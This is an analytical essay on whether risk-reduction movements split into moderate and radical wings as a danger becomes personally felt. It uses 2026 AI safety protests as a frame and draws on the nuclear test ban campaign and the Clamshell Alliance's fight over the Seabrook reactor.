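# How AI Safety Movements Fracture as Risks Become Personally Salient

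## What it means for a movement to split, and why fear might cause it

Movements against large technological or health risks, from nuclear weapons to AIDS, often divide into moderate and radical wings, and many people expect the division to widen when the danger starts to feel personal. That expectation now matters for AI safety, the movement of researchers and campaigners who want to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. In October 2026, activists rallied outside the headquarters of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for a freeze on rapid AI development (KQED, *Freeze AI Now*, 2026). On 21 November, the campaign group PauseAI drew about 1,000 people to a rally for a moratorium on advanced systems (Mills, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, 2026). By 2 December, 22-year-old Elliot Callender had reached the tenth day of a hunger strike outside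 Anthropic, which like OpenAI is a frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models). Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, sees a gap between the urgency that AI safety advocates express and their openness to drastic measures. Older movements offer some evidence on whether such a gap leads to a split, and whether fear causes it.

### Aims, methods and degrees of conflict

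The word "radical" can refer to a group's aims, its methods, or both. A moderate wing consists of groups that seek limited changes or work through lobbying, expertise, negotiation and lawful protest. A radical wing consists of groups that seek more sweeping changes or use disruptive methods. One group can fit both definitions. For example, a group that lawfully demands a total ban on a technology has radical aims but moderate methods.

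*The Role of Ideas*, a textbook chapter on social movements, sorts the branches of feminism on a grid of means and ends, and a similar grid works for risk campaigners. PauseAI makes a sweeping demand through a moderate tactic, a rally. The same chapter describes students at Gallaudet University, a school for the deaf, who used a radical tactic for a narrow demand when they blockaded the campus entrances to get a deaf president appointed. The American campaign of the 1980s to freeze nuclear weapons included the other two combinations. *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements*, by the sociologist Kretschmer, describes moderates in that campaign who lobbied politely for gradual cuts in weapons spending, and radicals who wanted a wholesale change in the conduct of war and broke into secure areas to pour their own blood on weapons.

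| | Lobbying and lawful protest | Disruptive methods |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited aims** | Nuclear freeze lobbyists | Gallaudet students |
| **Sweeping aims** | PauseAI's rally for a moratorium | Activists who poured blood on weapons |

Real groups fit less neatly into camps. The October rally outside OpenAI called for a freeze, which is a sweeping aim, but also asked Congress to write more thoughtful regulation, which is a fairly limited one. A hunger strike obstructs nobody, yet most people would hesitate to call it moderate. There may also be more than two camps. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies.

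"Split" also needs a careful definition. Kretschmer uses "infighting" for disagreement among activists who still share a movement, coalition or organisation. A faction is more serious because it is an organised rival group inside the movement. A schism is a formal break, in which members leave because they cannot resolve the conflict. Members of many movements argue for years without a schism, so bad-tempered argument is not evidence that anyone is about to leave.

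Kretschmer regards some conflict as inevitable in any movement of notable size, and several of its known causes have nothing to do with fear. Kretschmer cites William Gamson's comparison of 53 protest groups, which found that centralised groups with a clear hierarchy were best at avoiding schism, while decentralised groups were far more vulnerable. So a loosely organised movement that breaks up after an accident might have broken up anyway.

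A split's timing can also make it look like the reason for a movement's decline. A growing movement has enough money and enthusiasm for a breakaway group to survive alongside its parent, and outsiders barely notice the break. When the movement is shrinking, the same sort of quarrel gets a great deal of attention. Diarmuid Maguire's study of the British anti-nuclear movement, which Kretschmer also cites, found that disagreements over policy and strategy had existed from the beginning but became conspicuous only once the movement was in decline.

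### When a risk becomes personal

Personal salience is the degree to which people see a risk as a threat to themselves, their family or their home, and not only to society. People's views of the risk to themselves can change separately from their views of the risk to society. One version of this idea, which psychologists call the impersonal impact hypothesis, is that news coverage changes how common or important people think a problem is in general, but has much less effect on how likely they think it is to happen to them. Tests have supported the hypothesis.

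Radon shows how wide the gap can be. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Surgeon General's office announced that 80 million households should test their homes for this radioactive gas, which seeps out of the ground and can cause lung cancer. The test was simple and cheap, but hardly anyone responded. Witte (1995) recounts in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* that people underestimated how serious radon was and believed the level in their own home was lower than average.

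AI is an odd case because someone can believe that it might kill everyone, which logically includes them, without feeling personally threatened, much as people hold beliefs about the national debt. A poll in which more people rate AI as a serious problem is therefore weak evidence that personal salience has risen. Events may be a better guide. Sociologists use the term "suddenly imposed grievance" for a harm or threat that an event such as an accident abruptly imposes on people who were not active before, such as families living beside a leaking waste dump. The danger from advanced AI isn't concentrated in any obvious place, so it is harder to say who has the grievance.

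### When fear leads to action

Feeling threatened is not enough to make people act. Witte developed the extended parallel process model, first set out in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, to try to explain why fear appeals (messages meant to change behaviour by frightening people) sometimes fail or backfire.

According to the model, a person who hears a warning first appraises the threat, judging how bad it would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems trivial or remote, the process stops there, as it did with radon. If the threat seems real, the person then appraises efficacy, judging whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can take it (self-efficacy). As long as perceived efficacy outweighs perceived threat, people try to control the danger. For example, someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will use it. Once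 perceived threat outweighs perceived efficacy, people start to control their fear instead by denying the danger, avoiding thinking about it, or turning against whoever warned them.

Witte calls the crossover the critical point, and its position depends on efficacy. People who are confident in the remedy never reach it, however frightened they become, while those who think nothing can be done reach it at once. People in between act more as their fear grows, until the threat passes a moderate level and they give up.

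In this model, the level of threat determines how strongly people respond, and efficacy determines the kind of response. If that also applies to movements, it suggests one way fear could drive people apart. Two members who become equally frightened but disagree about what works would each respond more strongly, in different directions.

Witte's account may not apply neatly to campaigners. Its typical case is a person protecting their own body, whereas a campaigner's remedy is collective and depends on what thousands of others do. Witte suggests that people who live next to a nuclear reactor may deny the danger, ignore it or engage in angry protests, and counts all three as ways of controlling fear. Protesters who want the reactor closed would answer that closing it is a way of controlling the danger, and they seem to be right if they have some chance of succeeding.

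The experimental evidence supports part of the model. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found that behaviour changed most when a strong fear appeal came with a high-efficacy message. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, pooled 158 comparisons (19,736 participants) between people who received a fear appeal and people who received a weaker one or none. On average, the fear appeal shifted intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.31 standard deviations. The effect was 0.35 for messages stating that the recommended action works and 0.18 for messages that didn't address whether it works. Telling people that they were capable of the action made no clear difference. Messages that cast doubt on whether the action works still had a positive effect, of 0.23. This counts somewhat against the idea that low efficacy leads people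 straight into denial, though these messages may not have made people doubt the action.

The effect also varied widely by topic, from 0.55 for fear appeals about cancer to 0.06 for those about the environment or society, though the latter figure rests on only eleven comparisons. About 80% of the messages concerned health, so most of what psychologists know about fear and action comes from dangers that individuals can do something about alone. They know much less about the kind of danger that movements fight.

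Research on protest itself is more relevant, although it concerns anger more than fear. In *Explaining Radical Group Behaviour*, Tausch, Becker and colleagues (2011) surveyed German students during protests against tuition fees, Muslim students in India about the disadvantages Muslims face there, and British Muslims about British foreign policy. They wanted to know whether the feelings behind lawful protest also lead people to protest in ways that break the rules.

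The German survey of 332 students is the most useful because it asked about a long list of actions. The answers fell into three clusters: lawful activity such as demonstrations, non-violent rule-breaking such as blocking a university building or a highway, and violence such as arson or attacks on police. Angry students were more willing to protest lawfully, somewhat more willing to join a blockade, and no more willing to use violence. Contempt for the supporters of fees was linked to greater willingness to use violence but was not linked to the other two clusters. Students who believed that students could win were more willing to protest lawfully and less willing to use violence. They also tended to be more willing to join a blockade, but this link was not statistically significant.

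This qualifies the idea that people turn to radical methods when they lose hope. In this survey, the idea fits stone-throwing and arson but not civil disobedience, which looked more like an extension of ordinary demonstrations. In the other two surveys, the link between low efficacy and support for violence was not significant in India, and in Britain it held for violence against military targets but not against civilians.

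These surveys are limited evidence, because each questioned people only once and asked about intentions or approval rather than conduct. Tausch and colleagues acknowledge that cause might run the other way, with people who already favour violence talking down their group's chances to justify it. They also suggest that contempt may develop when earlier attempts to address an injustice have failed. If so, one would expect violent methods to follow political failure more closely than they follow fear.

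### Three rival accounts

Fear may split a movement by shortening time horizons. Suppose a lobbying campaign has a one-in-ten chance each year of winning the law it wants. A member who thinks twenty years remain before disaster gives the campaign an 88% chance of succeeding in time (1 − 0.9²⁰). A member who thinks three years remain gives it 27% (1 − 0.9³). Even if they agree about how bad the danger is and how good the lobbyists are, the second may decide it is time for direct action, such as blocking a doorway.

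According to Kretschmer, activists rarely know which strategy will work, and they worry that the wrong choice will waste whatever chance they had. When the stakes are high, they may want to expel or sideline the most extreme people among them. This fits the time-horizon account, in which existing members change their positions after fear rises and quarrel mainly about methods and pace. The account's weak point is that a short horizon does not obviously favour disruption. A member who thinks three years remain could just as well decide that only insiders, with access to ministers and company boards, can get anything done that fast.

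Others expect the opposite, that **fear unites a movement by making old differences look small**. Kretschmer notes that activists easily ignore ideological differences while they share a basic and necessary goal, such as ending a war, and that the differences emerge after they achieve it. If a frightening danger has the same effect, infighting should fall while the danger is vivid and return when it recedes or the movement wins something.

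Kretschmer takes a complication from Deborah Balser, who compared four cases of factionalism. In a stable environment, a decentralised movement can tolerate considerable dissent because each group goes its own way. Outside pressure creates a demand for unity, which makes the same dissent hard to accommodate and factionalism more likely to end in schism. Balser studied pressures such as policing and scarce resources, not the hazard that a movement campaigns against, so applying her point to fear of a hazard is something of a guess.

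In the remaining account, **fear brings in newcomers and the resulting growth divides the movement**, even if nobody changes their mind. Newer members lack the founders' close ties to one another, as Kretschmer observes, and often bring different values. Deciding everything by consensus may work for thirty friends but fail completely with three hundred strangers.

Simple arithmetic shows how much newcomers can do. Take a movement of 100 founders, of whom 20 are radical in their aims. An accident frightens 400 more people into joining, and 160 of them are radical. The radical share was 20%. It is now

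(20 + 160) / (100 + 400) = 180 / 500 = 36%

although every founder believes exactly what they believed before. The number of radicals matters as well as the share. Twenty people are a discontented corner of a meeting, whereas 180 can rent an office and start their own organisation. Even if the newcomers had been no more radical than the founders, there would now be 100 radicals, which may be enough for a schism.

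Newcomers can also make a movement more moderate. In the anti-nuclear revival of the late 1970s and 1980s, the old pacifist organisations wanted radical disarmament and an end to war. Few of the new activists shared that commitment, and most preferred moderate groups with limited goals. If 60 of a movement's 100 founders are radical but only 40 of its 400 newcomers are, the radical share falls from 60% to 20%, and the founders feel that they have lost their movement. Newcomers may also bring a separate cause. Extinction Rebellion, the British environmental group, helped to organise a march about AI in London on 5 December 2026. According to Mills, the marchers' demands included a halt to data centre expansion on environmental grounds.

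A survey that found 20% radicals before an accident and 36% afterwards would fit the time-horizon account and the newcomer account equally well. To tell them apart one has to follow the founders. If the people who were there at the start have moved, fear may have changed their minds; if they have stayed put while the membership changed around them, recruitment is the better explanation. Both can happen in the same year, of course, and historical records seldom allow a clean separation. Five questions get some of the way:

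1. **What made the risk personal?** There has to be some change in personal salience, ideally one with a date, before anyone can say that a split followed from it.
2. **Who joined?** The newcomer account depends on a wave of recruits who differed from the founders in aims, methods or background.
3. **What was the split about?** A dispute over methods fits shortened time horizons. A dispute over aims fits a changed membership better, and a dispute over money or control of the organisation may fit neither.
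4. **Did fear come before the split or after it?** A scare cannot have caused a quarrel that is older than the scare, though it may have made the quarrel worse.
5. **What happened to policy influence?** This means an effect on laws, regulation, official decisions or access to decision-makers, as distinct from publicity or membership. A split need not reduce it. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the change, for better or worse, that a radical wing causes in support for moderates or in their influence, and some officials have found moderates easier to deal with once they had met the alternative.

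## Radioactive fallout and the campaign against nuclear tests, 1957 to 1963

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric nuclear tests. Their governments treated testing as a question of military strategy, and most civilians left it to them. Fallout, the radioactive material an explosion scatters, made it a question of food safety. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific, code-named Bravo, exploded with a force of 15 megatons, though its planners had expected 8. The fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and radiation contributed to the death of one of them. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the case increased alarm worldwide, while the US Atomic Energy Commission denied that the tests were harming anyone's health.

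### Strontium in the milk

Much of the alarm concerned one isotope, strontium-90. The Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of St. Louis scientists and citizens, explained how it reached children in a public booklet, *Baby Tooth Survey*. The mushroom cloud carries strontium-90 into the stratosphere, and rain and snow gradually bring it down on fields far from the test site. Because it is chemically similar to calcium, plants absorb it, cows pass it into their milk, and it becomes part of the bones and teeth of children who drink the milk. About half the strontium-90 in the human diet came from milk.

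In December 1958 the committee set out to measure how much strontium from fallout had reached local children. The biochemist Herman Kalckar had suggested that summer using baby teeth as a record. A baby tooth takes up strontium while it forms, before birth and in infancy, and keeps it until the tooth falls out years later, so researchers could find out what had entered a child's body without taking a bone sample. Volunteers handed out forms through schools, libraries and drugstores, and collected 10,000 teeth in one month of 1960. A laboratory at Washington University crushed the teeth and measured their radioactivity with a counter shielded by steel from an old battleship. The laboratory started work in 1961, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia.

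*Incisors in the heartland*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports the survey's finding that the average St. Louis child born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as one born in 1950. That figure cannot have influenced the campaign against testing, because children born in 1963 did not start losing their baby teeth until about 1969. The survey results that the physician Eric Reiss presented to the Senate in 1963 must have come from older children. The survey also measured only exposure, and nobody followed the children to see who fell sick. Decades later, in 2001, a US government study tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests may have caused more than 11,000 American deaths.

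Collecting the teeth probably did more to make the risk personally salient than analysing them did. The committee believed its forms had reached virtually every household with children in Greater St. Louis. A parent who posted a tooth to the survey was treating the arms race as something that could affect their own child's body.

Two differences may help explain why fallout drew a public response when most Americans later ignored radon. A householder can believe that radon is worse next door, but fallout contaminated milk, and neighbours drank much the same milk. Radon also occurs naturally, whereas governments were causing fallout and could stop, so the remedy was political and easy to name.

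### SANE and the communists

That simple remedy attracted people who agreed on little else. In 1957 Norman Cousins, the editor of *Saturday Review*, helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE. Its first newspaper advertisement, signed by 48 prominent Americans, appeared that November and called on all countries to stop testing immediately. Readers formed local groups on their own initiative to pay for SANE's advertisements in other papers. *The Peace movement in America, 1961* (Glazer, 1961) reports that SANE soon had more than a hundred of these groups.

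Glazer attributes SANE's formation more to fear of fallout than to fear of nuclear war. In 1957 a bomber needed eight or ten hours to reach its target, which seemed to leave time for common sense to prevail, but fallout was already contaminating the food supply. SANE was a coalition of two older causes, world government and pacifism. Cousins had long campaigned for the first, and his co-chairman, Clarence Pickett, came from the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation with many pacifists.

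Other pacifists preferred to obstruct the weapons programme in person. In 1958 Albert Bigelow and the crew of the *Golden Rule*, who belonged to the Committee for Non-Violent Action, tried to sail into the Pacific test zone. In 1959 Marjorie Swann trespassed on a missile site in Omaha and received a six-month prison sentence. Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, describes a deliberate division of labour rather than a split. SANE worked through institutions and the Committee for Non-Violent Action worked outside them, partly so that the two would compete less. Swann had also helped to found the Congress of Racial Equality, a civil rights group, in 1942, as Maus (2026) records in *Intersectional Women's Networks of the early U.S. Nuclear Abolition Movement*, so she did not learn these methods through fear of fallout.

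SANE itself split over communism. On 13 May 1960 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee held a hearing on whether communists were organising a rally for SANE's New York branch (published as *Communist Infiltration in the Nuclear Test Ban Movement*). The rally went ahead six days later and filled Madison Square Garden. Senator Thomas Dodd, a member of the subcommittee, then publicly accused SANE of letting communists infiltrate it.

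SANE replied that it resented the intrusion and could enforce its own principles, but it then did much of what Dodd wanted. The national committee told the New York groups to apply for new charters, which barred anyone whose party discipline or political loyalties kept them from judging totalitarian countries by the same standards as others. About 25 of perhaps 50 groups refused, and some of them formed a rival Greater New York Conference of Peace Groups. This was a schism in the strict sense. Three people, including the chemist Linus Pauling, resigned from SANE's national boards and sponsoring committees. The veteran pacifist A. J. Muste was bitter that some of SANE's leaders had agreed to meet a member of Dodd's staff, and most of the movement's young people shared his view of the purge.

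Glazer supported the purge, which may have influenced his account of it. Even so, he thought that party members acting under orders had played no important part in SANE. He thought the larger problem was people outside the party who regarded the Soviet Union as a superior society.

Fear of fallout seems unlikely to have caused this quarrel. The three nuclear powers had suspended testing in late 1958, and by Glazer's account the issue gradually became less pressing. SANE's members fell out over an argument that American liberals had never settled after the McCarthy years, when a senator forced them to confront it. This fits Balser's finding that outside pressure makes a movement less able to tolerate dissent. Fear may have contributed earlier, by quickly filling SANE with people who shared a concern about contaminated milk but had never had to agree about the Soviet Union.

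### Russell leaves the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament

The British movement divided over methods. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) began in February 1958, when about 5,000 people came to its launch meeting in Westminster. Like SANE, it grew out of protest against tests and radiation, but it went further and called for Britain to give up nuclear weapons whatever other countries did. Its chairman, the clergyman John Collins, pursued this through lawful marches and hoped to win over the Labour Party. Its president was the philosopher Bertrand Russell.

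Russell had backed small groups of civil disobedients since the mid-1950s, so the disagreement was older than CND. In mid-1960 a young American, Ralph Schoenman, proposed combining their lawbreaking with CND's large numbers, which led to the Committee of 100. CND's own history quotes Russell as saying that he had no view in principle for or against civil disobedience. He regarded it as propaganda, because newspapers had mostly ignored the movement until people broke the law. SNAC's *Committee of 100*, an archival guide, adds that Labour's defeat in the 1959 general election had made more radical methods seem more necessary.

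Russell still timed his move to suit the Labour Party. In September 1960 he wanted to speak in support of direct action at a CND rally, but agreed not to because it might lose votes at Labour's conference the following month. He hoped to launch the new committee after a victory there.

The victory came at Scarborough, where Labour's leader, Hugh Gaitskell, lost all four votes on nuclear weapons, though not by large majorities. Trade unions cast their votes in blocks, and one union leader, Frank Cousins, controlled about a million votes. It is doubtful that ordinary Labour supporters agreed with the result. The World Socialist Movement's *The Leader and the Labour Party*, written at the time, cites a newspaper poll in which more than four in five of them thought Britain and America should keep the bomb. Russell resigned from CND the same month. Collins, who had learned about the Committee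 of 100 from a publisher, was reportedly very annoyed.

Gaitskell promised to "fight, and fight, and fight again", and his allies spent a year lobbying the party. By the summer of 1961 the shopworkers' and engineers' unions had rejected unilateral disarmament, and Labour's conference at Blackpool that autumn reversed the Scarborough decision. The Committee of 100, which had led a sit-down protest by thousands of people outside the Ministry of Defence in February, may not have been to blame. The Scarborough majorities were thin and Gaitskell's campaign was well organised, so CND could easily have lost the second vote even if Russell had still been its president.

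The time-horizon account, in which people who think disaster is near lose patience with slow methods, fits Russell better than anyone in SANE. He shared CND's aim but had tired of its pace. However, the calendar of nuclear tests shows no obvious scare before his decision.

| Period | American, Soviet and British tests | The campaigners |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 to late 1958 | Frequent tests in the atmosphere | SANE and CND form |
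| Late 1958 to August 1961 | None | New York groups leave SANE; Russell leaves CND |
| September 1961 to 1962 | More than 200 | Women Strike for Peace forms; mass arrests at British sit-downs |

Both schisms happened while testing was paused. Fear of nuclear war may have risen and fallen at different times from fear of fallout. CND kept growing during the pause, and the crowd at the end of its Easter march rose from at most 25,000 in 1959 to at least 60,000 in 1960, by the estimates Nehring gives. American Polaris missiles also gave the Committee of 100 a threat nearby, but they arrived in Britain in 1961, after the split.

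The committee was most active in the autumn of 1961, after the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. Russell, then 89, spent a week in prison that September. Prosecutors then charged six of the committee's members under the Official Secrets Act, and with its main organisers in jail the committee began to decline. McMaster University's *Fused, Fizzing, and Ready to Go Off* recounts that Russell called for 7,000 people to sit down outside the Air Ministry in September 1962 and had to cancel for lack of support. A month later the Cuban missile crisis brought the world close to nuclear war, but the committee did not recover, and Russell resigned from it in January 1963.

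### Mothers on strike

In the United States the new tests prompted a different kind of protest. On 1 November 1961 women in dozens of cities left their homes and jobs for a day to demand an end to the arms race. Calling themselves Women Strike for Peace, they spoke as mothers who objected to strontium-90 in their children's milk, which they could do without knowing anything about missiles. SANE had struggled to get a hearing from foreign policy experts, many of whom considered pacifists and supporters of world government woolly-minded.

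Speaking as mothers also helped women with very different politics work together. Swann joined in 1961, as did Virginia Naeve and Fay Honey Knopp, who had both worked with the Committee for Non-Violent Action. All three had used radical methods, yet they could take part alongside housewives who had never protested before. To that extent, fear for children seems to have kept people together.

The strikers faced the same accusation as SANE in December 1962, when the House Committee on Un-American Activities held three days of hearings, published as *Communist Activities in the Peace Movement*. Dagmar Wilson, who had started the strike, gave the opposite answer to SANE's, telling the committee that she could not control who joined the demonstrations and did not wish to. The group had no formal membership, so it had nobody to expel, and no schism like SANE's followed. This is only one comparison,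 and congressional investigators were probably less frightening in 1962 than a few years earlier. Still, it suggests that SANE's leaders had a choice, and that the new charter did more to break up the New York organisation than Dodd's accusation did.

### Who won the test ban

On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had originally hoped to ban all tests, but an underground explosion can look like a small earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites inside the Soviet Union. President Kennedy was willing to consider as few as five inspections a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept two or three and suspected that the inspectors would be spies.

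Cousins became a go-between almost by accident when Pope John XXIII asked him to see Khrushchev about relations between the Vatican and Moscow, and Kennedy asked him to carry a message about the test ban on the same trip, in December 1962. By the spring Khrushchev was angry because he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections, believing that was what Washington wanted, and the Americans had then asked for more. In April 1963 Cousins spent hours with him at his country retreat and got him to accept that the dispute was an honest misunderstanding. Cousins then urged Kennedy to make a conciliatory speech and supplied a draft, which Kennedy's speechwriter drew on for the address at American University on 10 June. Khrushchev called it the best speech by a president since Roosevelt, and negotiators agreed on a treaty within seven weeks.

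Wittner concludes in *Looking Back* that Cousins played a critical role. Pietrobon (2016), who used secret White House recordings, considers his role important but small. Cousins, SANE's leader, had been running private meetings between Americans and Russians at President Eisenhower's request since before SANE's purge. He later said that these meetings were part of the reason he was chosen for the job, so the purge may not be what made him respectable enough for it.

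Fear of fallout was one of several motives for the treaty. The missile crisis frightened both leaders, and Cousins himself called it a watershed in their thinking in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Norman Cousins, 1986*, held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting. Kennedy also worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he especially wanted to stop China. Two years before the treaty, Glazer had concluded that public opinion contributed almost nothing to the government's new interest in disarmament, which he attributed to its scientific advisers.

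The declassified record suggests that Glazer overstated his case. In April 1958 the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States", and that August Eisenhower offered to suspend testing. Officials were clearly worried about opinion, although much of it was foreign. The same record is also evidence against giving protesters the main credit for the treaty. Eisenhower proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone in April 1959, and the United States offered similar terms in 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev refused until 1963, and the missile crisis and his quarrel with China explain his change of mind better than pressure from American parents does.

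The movement's influence is easier to see in the Senate. Cousins directed a citizens' committee that campaigned for ratification, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. He remembered the vote as narrow, but 66 votes would have been enough. He also recalled that exempting underground tests had won over a powerful opponent, Senator Dodd.

CND achieved much less. Britain kept its nuclear weapons and the Polaris base opened. Public opposition worried the British government enough that it sought a joint say over the use of the American missiles, but CND acknowledges that the US government refused.

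### Why the movement emptied

The treaty removed the part of the danger that people had felt at home. The superpowers kept testing underground, where far less strontium could reach the milk, and Meyer points out that the number of tests rose after 1963. France and China, which had not signed, kept testing in the atmosphere for years, but on a much smaller scale. The arms race was at least as dangerous as before, but it was again a question of strategy.

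SANE's membership was already falling, and EBSCO's reference entry on the organisation says the treaty sped up the decline by easing anxiety about fallout. Meyer argues more generally that movements grow around demands short enough to fit on a placard, and shrink when governments appear to be dealing with the problem, even if they have not solved it. "Stop the tests" was such a demand, but a campaign to extend the ban to underground explosions would have had to explain how seismographs detect them. The suspension of testing in 1958 had also made SANE's main issue less urgent, which makes Meyer's explanation more convincing.

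The treaty is a weaker explanation for the movement's decline in Britain, where the Committee of 100 had dwindled before the signing. CND's Easter marches stayed large for two years after 1961, according to the retrospective *CND 1958-65*, but by 1965 most of its former activists were prioritizing other causes.

SANE looked for a new issue and chose the Vietnam War. This divided the organisation so badly that Cousins and other leading figures resigned. By then, few Americans still worried about fallout in their milk. SANE survived and joined forces with the nuclear freeze campaign in the 1980s.

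## Nuclear power: the Clamshell Alliance and Three Mile Island, 1976 to 1990

In the late 1970s, Americans again protested against nuclear technology in large numbers, this time against power stations. Their best-known organisation, the Clamshell Alliance of New England, was already bitterly divided when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Fear caused by the accident therefore cannot have started the quarrel, although the two sides did not formally separate until about three months later.

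### Occupying Seabrook

In 1976 the federal government allowed the Public Service Company of New Hampshire, a private utility, to build two reactors in Seabrook, a coastal town whose residents had voted against them. NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*, written by a former member, says that nearby beaches full of summer visitors made the danger of an accident especially compelling. The Alliance formed that July. Some of its founders had been active in the movement against the Vietnam War, and they took their method from Wyhl in West Germany, where thousands of people had occupied a reactor site in 1975 and got the plant cancelled.

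Police arrested 18 people at the Alliance's first occupation in August 1976, 180 at its second three weeks later, and 1,414 at its third in the spring of 1977. Hundreds of those arrested at the third refused bail and spent almost two weeks in National Guard armouries, until the governor agreed to release them. Their detention kept the story in the news. Downey (1986), who had attended the Alliance's meetings as a researcher, reports in *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* that about three dozen similar alliances formed around the country within a year.

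The Alliance made every decision by consensus. Local groups discussed a proposal until nobody objected, then sent spokespeople to a monthly coordinating committee. The spokespeople could only report what their groups had decided. One person with a serious objection of principle could block a decision for the whole Alliance, and a new proposal took at least two months to circulate. Members spoke of "consensus by attrition", which gave an advantage to those who could sit through a four-hour meeting.

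Some militants soon left the Alliance. In Fifth Estate's *Did Pacifists Block Militant Action* (1977), one of them describes walking out in the autumn of 1976, when the Alliance was a few months old, after the coordinating committee overruled a vote to let people join an occupation without training in nonviolence.

### The offer of a legal rally

The Alliance planned its fourth occupation for 24 June 1978, and by May it had trained more than 5,000 people. Members disagreed about whether to cut the fence when they reached it. The Alliance's founding statement allowed site occupations and "other means which put life before property". Some members argued that cutting a fence to stop a reactor put life before property. Others considered it violent, or thought it would lose the Alliance public support.

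New Hampshire's attorney general, Thomas Rath, knew about the dispute because the state police had been spying on the Alliance. A few weeks before the occupation, he offered part of the site for a legal rally, provided everyone left afterwards, and he told the press before he told the Alliance. Cindy Girvani Leerer, a coordinating committee member, describes what happened next in the Clamshell Alliance's *The Grapes of Rath*.

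At first the committee followed the rules. Its members consulted their local groups and returned to accept only on conditions that included an immediate halt to construction, which was in practice a refusal. The press then filled with talk of a violent invasion. Landowners near the plant had promised the occupiers fields for camping and assembling, and all but one withdrew. Local supporters called an emergency meeting and asked for the legal rally instead.

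When the committee met again, members from the coast said they could not take part in an occupation that their own neighbours opposed. After a very long session, the committee agreed to accept Rath's offer. Apart from some attempts to reach people by telephone, nobody had consulted the local groups. The Alliance had adopted a procedure for emergency decisions that spring in case the police arrested committee members, and few people had imagined that the committee would use it to call off an occupation.

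The fear that influenced this decision was fear of the protest. The landowners worried about violent demonstrators and about reprisals, and some residents had received threats.

Between 18,000 and 20,000 people came to the rally, and they left peacefully. Katz and Hunt (1984), in *Nonviolent Protest and Third Party Public Opinion*, interviewed 144 people in the Seabrook area by telephone over the following two weeks. About 83% described the Alliance's actions as mostly peaceful, so residents evidently didn't regard it as the mob its opponents had predicted. The survey also found that 58% thought the actions had helped the Alliance's cause, while 17% thought they had hurt it. There was no survey from before the rally, so it is hard to know how many minds it changed.

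Many members still felt betrayed. Some formed a caucus called Clams for Democracy, and those who wanted to occupy the site and resist removal became known as the "action faction". At a congress in January 1979, members considered 55 proposals and passed none. In March, more than 150 of them met for a weekend and agreed by consensus that a 90% majority could decide a question when consensus failed. They cheered and hugged one another, but made no decision about the fence.

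In June 1979 the militants proposed an occupation in which people would cut the fence and wear helmets and gas masks. Opponents replied that cutting fences was violent and that the equipment would provoke the police. Neither side could win the majority it needed, so the Alliance agreed to endorse the occupation if its supporters organised it separately. They founded the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook, which needed only a 75% majority to act. By the time of this schism, infighting had lasted nearly three years and the faction had existed for about one.

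### Two explanations that do without fear

The sociologist Steven Barkan analysed the Alliance's problems as they stood in 1978, before the schism. In Downey's summary, Barkan argues that a protest group needs solidarity among its members, and that a group too weak to cause serious disruption also needs public support. The Alliance could not assemble enough people to threaten the plant directly, so it chose tactics that outsiders would accept, and its solidarity suffered.

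Downey objects that the Alliance was weak partly by choice. Twenty thousand people ready to use bombs at Seabrook could have caused enormous disruption, but members ruled this out because of how they saw themselves. They believed industry and government were using nuclear power to dominate ordinary people, and they wanted to stop it without dominating one another. In 1977 consensus and civil disobedience seemed to do both. A year later, the Alliance could answer Rath in time only by breaking its consensus rule.

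Barkan's argument explains the decision better, because the Alliance could not replace the landowners' fields. Downey's explains why such a successful rally angered so many members. Both are more convincing here than an explanation based on fear of radiation.

Two of the mechanisms by which fear might split a movement seem to have operated at Seabrook, but with causes other than fear. Rapid growth made consensus harder to reach, as the newcomer account would predict, but the recruits of 1977 and 1978 joined after a triumph, and Leerer thinks many of them hoped for an experience like Woodstock. Militants also felt that time was short, but their deadline was the construction schedule. One supporter of the Coalition told The Christian Science Monitor in 1980 that the plant would certainly be built if opponents relied on the electoral system (*Antinuclear coalition set for fresh assault on Seabrook*).

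### The accident and its neighbours

On 28 March 1979, stuck valves, misread gauges and poor decisions led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which released radioactive gas. The health effects were not serious, but more than 100,000 people fled their homes, according to Missouri Western State University's *Walter Cronkite* (2016). Opinion shifted quickly even as far away as Austin, Texas. In a February poll, nearly 60% of people there had supported the city's share in a nuclear project. Nine days after the accident began, opponents took 49% of the vote on the question, according to The Dickinsonian, a student newspaper.

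The sociologist Edward Walsh did six years of fieldwork in the communities around the plant, surveying activists and sympathisers and interviewing defenders of the industry. His first major article, in 1981, made the accident the standard example of a suddenly imposed grievance. Many sociologists then believed there is always enough discontent to support a movement, and that protest depends on organisation and resources. The accident was a useful test of this view because it gave people a new grievance overnight, and protest around Harrisburg, the nearest city, rose sharply.

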